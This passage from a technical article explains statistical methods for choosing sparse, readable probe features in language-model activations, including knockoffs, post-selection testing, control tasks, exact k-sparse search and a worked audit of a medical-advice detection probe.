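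An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the large losses give an estimate of how many large wins are false. The procedure uses the smallest cut-off t for which

( 1 + number of scores at or below −t ) / ( number of scores at or above t )

is no larger than the share of false selections that the researcher will accept. In the three-feature example, the copy of x₃ would also have a correlation of 0.6 with x₁ and x₂, so it would be just as good a proxy. The original would gain no advantage from being selected often.

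Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the latents, to find latents in Pythia-70M that predict whether a film review is positive. At a target of 10% false selections, the procedure selected the 129 of 512 latents that scored higher than their copies by at least a cut-off margin. With 129 selected, the target allows at most 11 latents to score lower than their copies by that margin or more. The 10% applies on average over repeated experiments, so more than 13 of these 129 could be false.

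The guarantee also requires copies that match the real distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE latents are usually exactly zero. One of the ten highest-scoring latents was active in only 5.2% of the sentences, while a Gaussian copy would almost never be zero. If the probe can benefit from that difference, the comparison between a latent and its copy is no longer fair. Neurons and residual-stream coordinates may be closer to Gaussian, except for those with massive activations.

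The dictionary had 32,768 latents, too many to estimate their correlations from 4,096 sentences, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active. A latent that is only a proxy for a discarded one can therefore count as a true discovery. Near-duplicates also weaken the test. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.98, this way of generating copies gives each copy a correlation of at least 0.96 with its original, which then has almost no chance to stand out. The method applies this minimum to every feature, so one such pair weakens the test for all of them.

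### Testing weights after selecting them

An ordinary significance test assumes that the researcher chose the coordinate before looking at the data. If 9,216 independent coordinates are all unrelated to a concept, the largest of their test statistics will still be about four standard errors from zero, which normally corresponds to a p-value below 0.0001. Testing coordinates on the same texts used to select them will therefore make coincidences look convincing.

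The simplest procedure is to select coordinates on some texts and test their weights on others. Statisticians have also developed tests that use all the data and correct for the selection by comparing the observed result only with results that would have led to the same selected set. The exact versions assume linear regression with Gaussian noise and a λ fixed in advance, so they would be approximations for a logistic probe. Both approaches need independent texts, so fifty tokens from one conversation do not count as fifty observations.

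Even a valid test of a feature's weight depends on which other features are in the probe. If the probe contains only x₃, its weight differs from zero, and a test on new texts will confirm this. The interval for x₃'s weight centres on zero only after x₁ and x₂ are added.

When labels are scarce, a single split wastes many of them. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) instead uses nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection inside each training fold and scores it on the fold left out. The resulting accuracy estimate for the procedure isn't inflated by testing a selection on the data used to make it, though each fold may select different features.

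### Checking the probe with random labels

A probe can be accurate because it has learned a mapping of its own, instead of reading something the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. In a part-of-speech experiment, they gave each word type a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared, so a probe could predict the labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control is less informative about the model than one that scores 94% and 60%.

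A probe for whole texts needs a different control, because it can't use random labels on individual texts to predict the labels of new ones. Researchers could instead assign a random label to each author or template, then test the probe on new texts from the same authors or templates. An L1 probe with ten coordinates should do badly on this control, because it can memorise little with so few. Doing badly here counts in the probe's favour, but doesn't show that it selected the right ten coordinates.

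A more direct test is to rerun stability selection on shuffled labels, where every coordinate that passes is a false selection. Counting these shows whether the bound on false selections holds for real, correlated activations. But the test can't show how often stability selection picks a proxy that merely correlates with a relevant coordinate, because no coordinate is relevant to shuffled labels.

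### Searching for the best k coordinates

Exact k-sparse search looks for the k coordinates that give the lowest loss, without using an L1 penalty. There are about 10³³ ways to choose ten coordinates out of 9,216, too many to try. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, describes a method that treats whether to include each coordinate as a yes-or-no variable and uses a cutting-plane algorithm to rule out large numbers of combinations without fitting them.

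An exact search for the best k features removes the errors that shrinkage causes. In the three-feature example, an exact search for two features finds x₁ and x₂, which no L1 penalty does. An exact search for one feature picks x₃, so the answer depends on choosing k correctly.

A perfect solver doesn't remove near-ties, because those come from the data. Set P predicts slightly better than set Q overall, but Q would come out ahead in roughly one in six samples of 1,000 texts. The solver would then return Q and correctly certify it as the best choice for that sample. It would help more to exclude the winning set, run the search again, and publish every set whose loss is almost as low.

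Baker's own method takes less computation. It ranks the latents of an image model and searches for the shortest list whose probe keeps 95% of the full probe's accuracy. This rule is convenient for choosing k, but it can be lenient. If the full probe is 98% accurate, a shorter list passes when its probe is 93.1% accurate, even though that probe makes more than three times as many errors.

### A worked audit

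Suppose a company wants a readable probe that detects when a user is asking for medical advice. The company has 12,000 labelled messages, half of them positive. Many of the negative messages mention health without asking for advice, so the probe can't rely on topic alone. Its inputs are the average activations of 9,216 neurons in one layer. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The company splits its messages into 6,000 for selection, 3,000 for development and 3,000 for a final test. It keeps messages from the same conversation in the same split. It also prepares two shifted test sets, one of Spanish translations of the test messages and one of messages from another product.

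To prepare the inputs, the procedure standardises the neurons' activations using only the messages used for selection, and checks for extreme values. It then groups neurons so that every pair in a group has a correlation above 0.9, and trains a dense probe for comparison.

To select neurons, the company divides the selection messages into random halves 50 times, with the same share of positive messages in each half. It fits an L1 probe to each half until 70 neurons have entered the probe. Fourteen neurons pass the 80% cut-off. Two groups also pass, although none of their members passes alone. When the company shuffles the labels and repeats the procedure 20 times, no neuron passes.

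**Looking for proxies and alternatives.** It repeats the selection with random penalties. It also refits the probe on part of the development messages without each entry in turn, and measures the loss of accuracy on the rest. Four of the 16 entries look like this:

| Entry | Selection frequency | Frequency with random penalties | Highest correlation with a neuron outside the entry | Accuracy lost without it (points) |
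|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 212 | 100% | 99% | 0.44 | 2.9 |
| Neuron 5071 | 91% | 86% | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| Group of four neurons | 100% (at most 34% each) | 100% | 0.62 | 1.8 |
| Neuron 6630 | 88% | 57% | 0.71 | 0.0 |

Neuron 6630 looks like a proxy because its frequency falls sharply with random penalties and the probe is just as accurate without it, so the company removes it. A suppressor could also have a low frequency with random penalties, but removing it would make the probe less accurate. Neuron 5071 has a close alternative. When the company substitutes the alternative and refits the probe, accuracy stays the same, so the report lists both neurons.

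The company uses the development messages to learn new weights for the remaining 15 entries, using the average activation for each group. It uses the test sets only after this step.

| Test set | Short probe | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 91% | 94% |
| Another product | 87% | 92% |
| Spanish translations | 78% | 88% |

The short list loses three points on familiar messages but ten on the Spanish ones, so some of its entries probably respond to English wording.

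The report should give the selection frequency of every neuron that appeared in any fit, including those that missed the cut-off. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, the fits for GPT-2 selected 146 different coordinates, of which only 60 passed the 80% rule, so a list of those that passed would omit 86. Frequencies can also reveal agreement that comparing lists understates. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) used the Lasso to predict brain activity from SAE latents, separately for two halves of the stimuli. The top 15 latents from each half had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.58. But across the 19 latents on at least one list, the selection frequencies from the two halves had correlations of 0.85 and 0.87 in the two datasets tested.

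The company should also publish the members of each group, the close alternatives, the results with shuffled labels, and the accuracy of both probes on all three test sets. If it runs the five diagnostics that Cavus and colleagues proposed, it should include those results too. With this evidence, it can claim that the probe detects requests for medical advice in English and that most of the list would be selected again on similar messages. It would need to intervene in the running model before claiming that the model uses these neurons.
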